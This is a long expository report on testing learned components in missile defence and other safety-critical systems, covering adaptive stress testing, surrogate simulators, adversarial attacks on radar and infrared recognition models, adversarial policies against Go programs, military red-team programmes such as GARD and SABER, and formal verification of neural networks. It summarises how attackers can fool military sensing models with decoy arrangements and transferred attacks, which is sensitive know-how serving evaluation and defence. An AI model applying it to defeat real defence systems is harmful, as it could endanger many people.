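Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A search algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulator, and testers reward it for causing the system to fail in a plausible way. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the algorithm receives a bonus if the run ends in failure and otherwise receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided failure. At every time step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, which is usually negative.

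Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable route to failure gets the best total score. A failure that needs one event with a probability of one in 10,000 loses 9.2 points, while one that needs three separate one-in-100 events loses 13.8, so the algorithm would choose the single event. The algorithm uses the penalty for near misses to identify which safe runs are worth building on.

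Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They had only the compiled program and could not inspect its logic. In 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found near mid-air collisions, meaning the aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain Monte Carlo found none.

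With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. One cause was that the system coordinated aircraft in pairs. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were given the same instruction, so they kept converging without separating in height. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it. A fire-control network that coordinates several interceptors could have similar faults.

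The 18% and 25% figures come from encounters that began in positions likely to cause trouble, and in which the algorithm then chose unfavourable chance events, so they are not collision rates. Conventional simulation of 75 million encounters gave rates of 3.6 near collisions per 10,000 encounters for ACAS X and 4.4 for the older system, TCAS.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. In 28 of these 27,000 paths, ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39 paths in which only TCAS had a near collision. ACAS X, the newer system, was safer on average but had failures that TCAS avoided. Developers could run the same comparison between the old and new versions of a discrimination model whenever they retrain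 it.

### A commercial truck

Lee and colleagues used a tree search, which keeps a branching record of the disturbances it has tried. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning and found failures that were more likely to occur, using less computation. Most such studies used simple driving programs that crash easily, until Warner and colleagues applied the method to a truck. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead, and the algorithm adds errors to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position.

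The 2,000 plain runs produced no collisions, which shows only that the collision rate is probably below 0.15%. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 further runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. But the collisions were similar to one another and resulted from very unlikely measurement errors. Diffusion-based sampling, an alternative, repeatedly keeps the 30% of runs that came closest to a collision and trains a generative model to produce more like them. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, at 52 cents per collision, but these were more varied and resulted from measurement errors that were much more plausible.

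In four of those nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software. Missile testers would need to sort failures in the same way, because an interceptor will miss a target that has turned beyond its reach even if the guidance policy has no fault.

Testers can also use a search to prepare for importance sampling. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), of NASA, warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that making failures occur sooner can produce misleading probabilities. They use an adversarial search to help choose q and then apply the weights.

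### Surrogates and simulators of different detail

A surrogate is a fast approximation of a slow simulator. Testers often use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the result at untried conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They fit the surrogate to a small set of simulator runs, then choose the next run where the predicted result is close to the boundary between success and failure and the uncertainty is high. They add the new result, refit the surrogate and repeat. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) describes this kind of procedure for slow computer models, including those used in aircraft design.

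If testers then count failures in the surrogate, its errors directly affect their estimate. They can avoid this by using the surrogate only to choose q, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), and counting failures in the real simulator. A poor surrogate then wastes runs but does not bias the estimate, as long as q gives each possible failure some chance of being drawn.

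Choosing runs for their effect on the final result can work better than trying to reduce the surrogate's error everywhere. *Sensitivity-Driven Adaptive Surrogate Modeling for Simulation and Optimization of Dynamical Systems* (2025) tested this on a notional hypersonic vehicle whose aerodynamics were slow to compute. Picking the calculations that would most affect the predicted trajectory worked better than picking them at random or wherever the surrogate was least accurate.

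*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains the surrogate on a stand-in agent and corrects it as results arrive from the agent under test. A fixed share of tests, ε, comes at random from natural conditions, and the rest come from conditions the surrogate rates as risky. In theory the random tests will eventually find every failure, but if ε is 10% and the surrogate overlooks a one-in-a-million failure, finding it will take 10 million tests on average, ten times as many as with plain Monte Carlo.

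Testers can also combine a fast simulator with a detailed one. Suppose that missiles get through in 2% of 100,000 fast runs. The testers repeat 1,000 of those runs in the detailed simulator, and the results differ in ten, with eight failing only in the detailed simulator and two only in the fast one. The net difference of six in 1,000 raises the estimated failure rate to 2.6%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 2,500 detailed runs. If the simulators disagreed in more than about 25 of the 1,000 cases, the combined estimate would be no more precise than one from the 1,000 detailed runs alone.

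*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that US defence testing needs to combine evidence in this way because different organisations run the contractor, developmental and operational tests, and these tests differ in realism.

### Adaptive sampling for missile defence

The Missile Defense Agency has paid for software that chooses which simulations to run. It wanted "heat maps" of how well different arrangements of the defence would work against different threats, and running every combination would have taken too long. OptTek supplied the software, and its case study *Missile Defense Agency* states, without giving figures, that a Gaussian-process method produced good maps with "vastly fewer" runs than competing methods.

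Inknowvation's *Concurrent Kriging for Modeling and Simulation Analysis* reproduces contract summaries that the agency approved for release, which are the closest thing to an official account. The summaries confirm that the agency funded the work under contracts that ran between 2016 and 2022, and they repeat the claim without measurements. They also describe a plan to use medium-detail simulations to choose the smallest set of scenarios for more detailed tests. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a further award to the company in August 2024, worth up to $150,000, for benchmarking missile defence simulations.

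OptTek's *NAVSEA / PEO-IWS* reports that, in work on the Navy's Aegis system, the company's software found the best radar settings in 75 runs out of 432 possibilities. That is over 80% fewer runs than trying every possibility, but the problem was small enough to run in full.

In a conference paper from the same company, *Simulating a Maritime Anti-Air Warfare Scenario to Optimize a Ship's Defensive System*, Hall, Thengvall and Schauer (2019) simulated an attack by 30 cruise missiles on a notional ship. The defence had more than 55 trillion possible combinations of settings, and the program tried 4,493 of them in about seven hours. It searched for the best settings for the defender, but the same kind of program could search for the worst attack.

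Hall and colleagues simulated each combination 30 times and treated survival in all 30 as a survival probability of 1. Thirty successes show with 95% confidence only that the probability is at least 0.905. That bound is too high for a combination picked from thousands, because some of them will have survived all 30 attacks by luck. Developers would need to rerun the selected combination many more times with fresh random numbers.

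Military researchers have also searched for rare outcomes directly. *AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* (2024) simulates aircraft choosing a route through air defences, where only a few narrow routes are safe. A popular search method found one of these routes and missed the others. Methods designed to find several separate solutions found the safe routes with about 3% of the computation that plain Monte Carlo needed. Each safe route that a search misses is a gap the defender will not know to close. There seems to be no public record of a comparable search for rare failures of a learned component in missile defence.

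### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search ended without a near collision. Lee and colleagues note that either no collision was possible from that starting position or the algorithm failed to find one, and the result does not show which. Corso and colleagues explain that running a black-box system to prove it has no failures could take an impossibly large, even infinite, number of runs.

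In the truck tests, the search's settings strongly affected how often it found failures. With the usual learning rate, which controls how strongly each result changes the algorithm's behaviour, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 96% of its training runs. When Warner and colleagues made the rate about three times higher or six times lower, the figure fell to 3%, even though the truck's software was the same. A developer who happened to use a poor setting could see few collisions and wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

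The 3-divided-by-n rule does not apply to these runs either, because it requires random draws, and an adaptive search may concentrate all its runs in a small part of the possible conditions. Testers could measure how well a search finds faults by planting known ones in a copy of the system and counting how many the search detects, though this covers only the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

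### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search often reaches extreme conditions, where testers have the least flight data to check the simulator against, so some of the failures it finds are artefacts of the simulator. Several of the ACAS X near collisions involved a pilot suddenly swerving towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these even less likely than in their model, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that would have warned the pilot. In another case, they could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions.

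Errors in the disturbance model can also cause a search to miss realistic failures. The truck study treats the measurement error at each time step as independent of the last. Under that assumption, a sensor that reads one standard deviation too far for 100 steps in a row is about e^50 times less likely than one with no error. A misaligned sensor would produce this kind of persistent error, which is among the most ordinary sensor failures, but a search rewarded for likelihood would tend to avoid it.

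A failure traced to a simulator error is still useful to developers, even if it could never happen in flight, because a learned policy has usually trained in the same simulator and may have come to depend on the same error. The failure also gives the simulator's builders a specific case to correct, and it can help test planners decide what to measure in the next flight.

This benefit doesn't extend to errors that make the system succeed in simulation. The simulator that van Hamersveld and colleagues used for their interceptor drone never produced false detections, so no search within it could have found the engagement in which the real drone flew towards what may have been a bird.

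### Conditions that an attacker chooses

Adaptive stress testing rewards a search for finding likely failures, which makes sense for noise and weather but not for an opponent's decisions. If a failure requires an arrangement of decoys that the disturbance model rates as improbable, the test will rank it far down the list, even though an attacker could use that arrangement every time.

Testers can deal with this by separating the two kinds of condition. They leave noise and weather to the disturbance model, and let the search choose the number of missiles, their timing and their decoys from a set A of attacks that the opponent could plausibly mount. The result to report is then

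worst-case failure rate = the maximum, over all attacks a in A, of P(failure | a).

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of failure for each attack, and a surrogate model can help choose which attack to simulate next. The result still depends on which attacks people chose to include in the set A, because the search cannot select a decoy that nobody has modelled.

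## Deliberate attacks on learned models and the use of red teams

An opponent can use attacks that a simulator does not include, and learned models have a weakness that hand-written rules mostly lack. A small, carefully chosen change to an input can make a model give a confident wrong answer, even when random changes of the same size make no difference. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that they could manipulate models in this way, according to *SABER*, a summary by the Pentagon research agency DARPA of its programme for attacking military AI.

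### What an attacker must know and be able to change

Suppose a model f gives an input x its correct label y. The attacker looks for a change δ, within the set S of changes that the attacker can actually make, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Deliberate changes to a model's input do more harm than random noise because their effects add up. In a hypothetical image of 10,000 pixels, a barely visible change to any one pixel might move the model's score by 0.001, up or down. If every pixel changes at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score moves by about 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1. If an attacker chooses every change to push the score the same way, it moves by 10, a hundred times as much. Testers who add random sensor noise may therefore find nothing wrong with a model that a deliberate attack would defeat.

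To choose changes to the input that all add to the model's error, the attacker needs to know something about the model. An attacker who has the weights ("white-box" access) can calculate the best direction for each change. One who can only submit inputs and observe the outputs ("black-box" access) has to work it out from many queries. An attacker with neither can train a substitute model on similar data, design the attack against that model, and hope that it transfers to the real one.

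The set S depends on what the attacker has access to. A digital attack alters the numbers in a data file, so in practice the attacker must first break into the computer or data link. A physical attack changes the object or its surroundings, so the sensor records misleading data without any break-in. Physical attacks are the greater concern in missile defence because the attacker already builds the warhead and the decoys.

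### Experiments on radar recognition

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, attacked models that identify military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. This type of radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a picture of the ground. They trained five models on MSTAR, a widely used collection of such images, and the models identified 98.8% to 99.7% of the test images correctly. They then simulated placing radar-reflecting objects on and around a vehicle, and searched for the arrangement that caused the most errors.

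The tests measured the attack's success by its fooling rate, the share of previously correct identifications that it turned into wrong ones. In most of the tests, the attacker did not know the radar's viewing direction in advance.

| Simulated attack on the main model | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Objects arranged at random, direction unknown | 7.4% |
| Optimised arrangement, direction unknown | 69.1% |
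| Same, with fewer objects | 40.7% |
| Same, with more objects | 82.2% |
| Optimised arrangement, direction known exactly | up to 99.2% |

A fooling rate of 69.1% would reduce the main model's accuracy from 99.6% to about 31%. The same number of objects arranged at random would leave accuracy at about 92%, so a tester who tried only random clutter would have thought the model fairly robust.

The attacker did not always need access to the target model. An arrangement prepared on the main model fooled one of the others 76.9% of the time, though attacks prepared on the other models transferred less well. Accuracy was not a reliable guide to robustness among these five models, since the hardest to fool had the lowest ordinary accuracy, 98.8%.

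These results all come from simulation. The simulator left out radar shadows and signals that bounce between the vehicle and the objects, and the attacker was assumed to place the objects precisely and know the radar well. Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack on a real radar of this kind.

Two other attacks on radar images are also digital. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly distorted the shape of radar images in *SRAW-Attack*. They report that this "significantly degrades" leading recognition models and is harder to notice than earlier attacks. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) limited their changes to ones that resemble the effect of a jammer. They see "strong potential for physical realization", which is a claim about future work. An attack on an automatic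 missile defence system need not look natural if no person will examine the radar data in time, so defenders can take less comfort from the effort these researchers put into stealth.

Research on high-resolution range profiles is more relevant to warheads in space than research on ground vehicles. A range profile records how strongly an object reflects at each distance along the radar's line of sight, and a radar can collect one quickly. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) notes that most models for recognising objects from these profiles still assume clean or only mildly corrupted data. Jamming adds false peaks that overlap with the real ones. It can impair recognition without being tailored to a particular model, because any change this large can take the input outside the training data.

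Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, tried to make a network more robust by giving it a mathematical description of how one common type of jamming distorts a target's radar range profile, so that it could learn features that survive the distortion. This should help when the description is right, but an opponent may switch to another type of jamming. The Pentagon's test office already considers the jamming in official missile defence tests too limited.

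### Experiments on infrared recognition

Physical attacks in infrared have mostly targeted software that detects people. These tests are cheap because a volunteer can wear or carry the altered material in front of a camera. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) notes that most physical attacks have used visible light and that infrared ones have drawn attention only recently.

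*AdvDyn* (2026) reports that its method hid people from infrared detectors at various distances and angles and in different surroundings. The tests covered one person at a time, only in long-wave infrared. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) argues that a practical attack must work on many different targets, use materials that produce the intended heat pattern, and still work when the target changes shape. It concludes that earlier methods do not fully meet these requirements.

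Success rates from different experiments are hard to compare. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports that previous researchers evaluated their attacks inconsistently, and it proposes a standard set of measures. It also reports better concealment than earlier methods in both digital and physical tests.

The kill vehicles of the US midcourse system also use long-wave infrared sensors. According to the American Physical Society, however, the warhead and the objects around it appear as points of light about a minute before impact, and the sensor cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. A pattern on an object's surface cannot mislead a sensor that receives only a point of light, so the experiments on people apply, at most, to the end of an engagement. Before that, an attacker could still affect each point's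 brightness and how it varies, which is the information a discrimination model would have to use.

Some defences work well against the attack they were designed to stop. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found that existing defences failed against its attack, then introduced a detector that reached an F1 score of up to 99%. An F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number. The attack in that test was not designed to evade the detector, and an opponent who knew about the detector would try to evade it too.

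### Opponents trained to exploit one policy

An adversarial example usually changes one input. An adversarial policy is a whole way of behaving, which an attacker trains by reinforcement learning to beat one particular opponent. The attacker freezes the opponent's policy v, plays against it repeatedly and searches for the policy a that maximises

P(a beats v).

Because the frozen policy cannot adapt, the attacker needs only one reliable way to make it blunder and does not have to be good at the game in general.

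The best-known case comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against KataGo, a freely available program that plays better than any human. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games, although they did not play Go well. Their main method, the "cyclic" attack, leads the program to form a ring of stones and then exploits its failure to detect that the ring is in danger. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

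KataGo's developers could have recorded millions of wins without finding this weakness, because strong opponents rarely play in a way that exposes it. Further training against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds in which the attacker and defender retrained against each other, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new adversaries found another version of the cyclic attack, which suggests that the programs had learned to avoid particular examples but not the general danger.

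### From Go to missile defence

KataGo's attackers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of their target, but a country planning a missile attack could practise only against its own simulation of the defence and might get just one real attempt.

An attacker can try several countermeasures in one salvo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten missiles each carry a different countermeasure, and that each has an independent 10% chance of defeating the defence. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the missiles carry nuclear warheads, even one getting through would be a catastrophe for the defender, so a success rate that would be poor in Go could be enough for the attacker.

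Physical limits help the defender more. A Go program has exact control over where its stones go, but a decoy has to survive launch and then fool sensors whose positions and settings the attacker may not know. In radar simulations by Lemeire and colleagues, uncertainty about the viewing direction cut the fooling rate well below the 99% possible with perfect knowledge, but the rate was still high enough to make the model useless.

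Keeping the model secret also helps, but nobody can say in advance how much. The Go attack transferred to programs that the adversary had never played, and the radar attacks transferred well to some models and poorly to others. A missile defence model trained on secret data may differ more from an attacker's substitute than these models differed from one another. But the model could leak. Hackers have already attacked Golden Dome's contractors, and stolen weights would reveal the behaviour of every interceptor that carried them.

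Missile developers are worse off than Go programmers in one respect, because they can't generate unlimited realistic examples of another country's decoys. The rules of Go are completely known, so programmers can generate as many realistic training games as they need, and Tseng and colleagues chose it as a favourable setting for building a robust program. The Go experiments can't be used to estimate the probability that a real attack would succeed, but they are good evidence that a program with a strong average record may still lose to a simple, repeatable attack.

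### Red teams with little knowledge and with full access

A red team is a group assigned to defeat a system in order to find its weaknesses, and it can invent decoys that no simulator includes.

The US Air Force set up one such programme in 1999, the Space Countermeasures Hands On Program, or Space CHOP, which targeted satellites and other space systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that three or four times a year, four young officers spent four months looking for a weakness in one system, using only what they could find on the internet, in libraries or by telephone. Most had a background in engineering or physical science, but none had worked on space systems. They were meant to imitate terrorists or a hostile state with modest resources. Kleiman (2006), in *Group chops away at space system's weaknesses*, an Air Force news release, states that the teams succeeded "more often than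 not", but does not say which weaknesses they found.

These results are informative because the teams had few advantages. If four newcomers can find a weakness in four months, a government with specialists and years to prepare probably can too. A failed search by the newcomers would be only weak evidence that such a government would also fail.

In 2010, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, recommended that government laboratories and academic groups have "full inside knowledge" of the relevant missile defence programmes and supply "Red Team challenges". Congress had asked for a study of midcourse discrimination, which a summary by the Federation of American Scientists describes as difficult even without deliberate countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency released an unclassified summary of JASON's study seven years later, according to the American Physical Society.

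Inside knowledge lets a red team find weaknesses faster and explain them to the engineers. It also makes the results conservative, because a real attacker would probably know less. An outside team better shows what an attacker could discover from public information. For a learned model, this is roughly the difference between white-box access and no access.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on deceiving military AI. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), worked mainly on defence. DARPA's *GARD* explains that most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks, and that the programme aimed for defences against broad categories of attack. Its researchers released a virtual testbed called Armory for testing defences against known attacks, a software toolbox, a data set for studying physical attacks on object detectors, and training material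 with examples of common defences.

Bruce Draper, who managed DARPA's GARD programme, said that trust in a system often depends on knowing that it "has been tested by a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data" (DARPA, 2021). By 2024 DARPA had passed some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and GARD was due to end that fiscal year. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses". DARPA's summary of GARD includes no measurements of how well these defences worked and no indication that researchers tried them on a missile defence system.

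The later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on attack. It is meant to build a red team that combines physical changes, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA started it because researchers had usually tested such attacks in simulation or under controlled conditions, and nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings. DARPA concluded that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

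In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, SABER's manager, Bastian (2025), described two nine-month exercises of four experiments each. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Bastian argued that the two machines differ enough for the techniques to carry over to new battlefield systems. However, neither is much like an interceptor, which meets its target only once, at several kilometres a second.

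The programme scores the red team by

R = 1 ÷ (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a standard scale, and the weights θ add up to one. A better attack makes P smaller and R larger. But suppose that the three weights are equal and that P, T and C are all 0.5, which gives R = 2. If the team then halves its preparation time, R rises to 2.4. That 20% gain is the improvement Bastian wants by the third experiment, yet the vehicle performs no worse than before. Anyone using SABER's results to judge a weapon would need the three measurements separately.

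Two features of SABER's design would be useful in missile defence. The red team will try white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), so the experiments should show how much secrecy protects a system. The team may also attack any part of the chain that affects the AI, including sensors, stored training data and the links between them. In *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian told SIGNAL Media that testers had focused too much on the model alone.

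SABER will share its findings with the teams that run the vehicle and drone, but improving their defences is outside its scope. BAE Systems won a contract of about $3.9 million in February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract for $4 million in May. The two contracts together cost less than 4% of one midcourse intercept test. DARPA has published no results and must approve anything the contractors want to publish.

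### The dispute over countermeasures

The American Physical Society's panel considers countermeasures the main reason the midcourse system cannot be relied on. An attacker could make decoys resemble the warhead, make all the objects look different from one another, or hide the warhead inside a balloon. The panel expects effective countermeasures to be widely available, and notes that US intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that Russia and China would probably be willing to sell the technology. The panel's chair repeated the argument in *Golden Dome* (Lamb, 2026), adding that orbital interceptors used against warheads in midcourse would face the same discrimination problem at greater expense.

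Supporters of missile defence acknowledge that countermeasures will improve. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours stronger defences, expects North Korean and Iranian countermeasures to become more sophisticated as technology gets cheaper (*2026 Index of US Military Strength*, 2026). Supporters and critics disagree about whether defenders can keep up.

The most detailed proposal for doing so came from the US National Academies in 2012. Radars and infrared sensors would watch the same group of objects for a long time, and the system would combine their data and keep sending updates to the kill vehicle. The defence would check the result of each shot before firing again. Golden Dome's leaders also want AI to combine sensor data, but they have published no test of a learned discrimination model against realistic countermeasures.

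The case for fusion rests on a simple calculation. For each object,

odds of being the warhead = starting odds × L₁ × L₂,

where L₁ is how many times more likely the radar measurement would be if the object were the warhead than if it were a decoy, and L₂ is the same ratio for the infrared measurement. With one warhead among ten objects, the starting odds are 1 to 9. If L₁ is 9, the odds become even, and if L₂ is also 9, they become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. This works only if the infrared measurement adds new information. If the same feature of a decoy misleads both sensors, the second one adds nothing and the probability stays at 50%.

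If the warhead and the decoys differ, a learned model could raise these ratios by finding patterns in long, noisy records that engineers would miss. But if a balloon makes them look the same to every sensor, both ratios are 1 and the probability stays at 10%, however good the model is and however much computing power it uses.

An attacker could also blind the sensors. The American Physical Society cites Pentagon research from 1963 on radar signals passing through electrically charged gas, which a high-altitude nuclear explosion would create. The gas changed the apparent radar size of objects by a factor of up to 10,000, even when it was far thinner than an explosion would leave. If a model were trained only on clear radar signals, its training data would contain no inputs like these.

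The United States has not built the system that the National Academies proposed. The American Physical Society found that the midcourse system lacked continuous coverage by the high-resolution radars in the design and had only a limited ability to fuse radar and infrared data. The Next Generation Interceptor's multiple kill vehicles would help somewhat by letting the defence attack more objects when it cannot tell which is the warhead. As of 2021, no flight test of the midcourse system had included complex countermeasures, and Lamb's talk suggests that this had not changed by 2026. On the public evidence, the critics have the stronger case. Secret data could weaken it, but only if they include tests against decoys that the defence's designers did not choose.

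### Interpreting a red-team result

A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness that an attacker with the same knowledge and equipment could exploit. If an attack fails, or an automated search finds nothing, there may be no weakness to find or the attempt may have missed it.

The choice of search method alone can greatly change how vulnerable a model appears. Lemeire and colleagues gave four search programs the same number of attempts against the same radar model. The least successful reached an average fooling rate of 35%, and the most successful reached 64%. Further tuning raised the best result to 69%. A red team that used only the weakest program would have reported about half the fooling rate that the tuned program achieved.

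Let p be the probability, before the exercise, that a model has a serious weakness, and let s be the chance that the team would find it if it were there. If the team finds nothing, the probability that the weakness exists is

p × (1 − s) ÷ [p × (1 − s) + (1 − p)].

If the probability that a weakness exists starts at p = 50%, and a team with a 90% chance of finding it finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. If the team has only a 30% chance, it falls to about 41%. Evaluators can estimate this chance, s, by planting known weaknesses, as with an automated search, though planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

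A useful red-team report would state who was on the team, how long they worked, how many queries they made, whether they had the weights or the training data, and which physical changes they could make. An officer could then judge whether a likely opponent has more time or knowledge than the team did. A week on a test range with no access to the model might represent an attack by a small armed group fairly well, but it would be weak evidence of how the model would perform against a state that had stolen the weights and spent five years building decoys.

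A red team's result also applies only to the version of the model it attacked. When developers repair a weakness, repeating the old attack shows only whether they fixed that example. Several repaired Go programs passed that check and then lost to new adversaries. A red team therefore needs time to develop a new attack on each repaired model before anyone relies on it.

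## Mathematical proof and run-time limits

A red team can miss a weakness. For some networks, engineers can settle whether one exists with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to test. Where they cannot prove enough, they can use run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides the learned component if that component leaves set limits.

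### A proof worked by hand

Formal verification starts from a property, which consists of a set of inputs X and a condition on the network's output. A program called a verifier tries to show that

f(x) meets the condition for every x in X,

where f is the network. It ends with a proof, with a counterexample (an input in X that breaks the condition), or with no answer because time ran out.

Most verified networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. Take an invented network that receives an aiming error x, between −1 and 1 degree, and returns a thruster command y:

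h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = 2h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the thruster is safe as long as y is at most 2.5. The crudest check bounds each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 3, which is not low enough to prove the thruster safe. The bound is loose because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

The verifier can instead split the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, h₂ is zero and y = 2x, which is at most 2. If x is negative, h₁ is zero and y = −x, which is at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. If the safe limit were 1.5, the first case would produce a counterexample, since x = 0.9 gives y = 1.8.

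With n neurons there can be 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by bounding each neuron's output with a straight line. Over this range h₁ is at most (x + 1) ÷ 2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x) ÷ 2, so y is at most 1.5 + x ÷ 2, which never exceeds 2. This proves the property without splitting it into cases, because both bounds are written in terms of the same x. The best current tools compute such bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

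### Collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its rules originally filled a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft computers. Developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

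In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks because even 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out faults between the tested points. They proved for 42 networks that an aircraft directly ahead never produces a "clear of conflict" advisory. Proving another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took an average of 2.7 hours per network for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on four more. They also found a counterexample in which one network gave advice inconsistent with the lookup table. Signs of that fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

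Proving these properties does not prove that the aircraft will not collide, because each property concerns a single output, and an encounter is a long series of outputs, each of which changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this whole loop by working backwards from collisions. They divided all the collision states into small cells and computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on rounded versions of those positions to check whether the networks would have given the command that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more than 18.5 km apart, where encounters begin.

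Bak and Tran assumed conditions that made the problem easy for the networks, with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the networks' commands, and an intruder flying in a straight line at constant speed. They still found cases in which the original networks allowed a collision. When they restricted the speed of the protected aircraft, they could prove that a version with rounded inputs was safe.

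### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools at the latest annual competition settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu properties, proving 139 and disproving 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track.

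| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Properties settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a simulated quadrotor stable | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Certify safety in nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Classify small pictures (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Classify photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

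The result for the largest network is weaker than its size suggests, because some of the properties checked on it allow only one pixel of a photograph to change. The control networks, which are closest to guidance, are tiny. Gaudet's fully learned flight controller would be harder to verify in a closed loop than the system Bak and Tran analysed, which made one decision a second and whose only memory was the previous advisory. Gaudet's controller also has a memory, and its simulator runs 500 steps a second. A four-second engagement is about 2,000 steps, each depending on the ones before, and small errors in the bounds can grow at every step.

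A new format for writing properties lets a single property refer to several networks. Developers who retrain a model could use it to specify that the new version's outputs must never differ from the old version's by more than a set amount. Proving this would provide stronger evidence than replaying old test cases.

Verifiers can themselves be wrong. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, largely because of a late bug. The winner made one such error, and the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, made none. In one set of 200 properties, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200, while the next best tool proved 123. False proofs would have been hard to detect in that set because few known counterexamples remained, and ACT had given ten wrong answers elsewhere.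 The organisers eventually want each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

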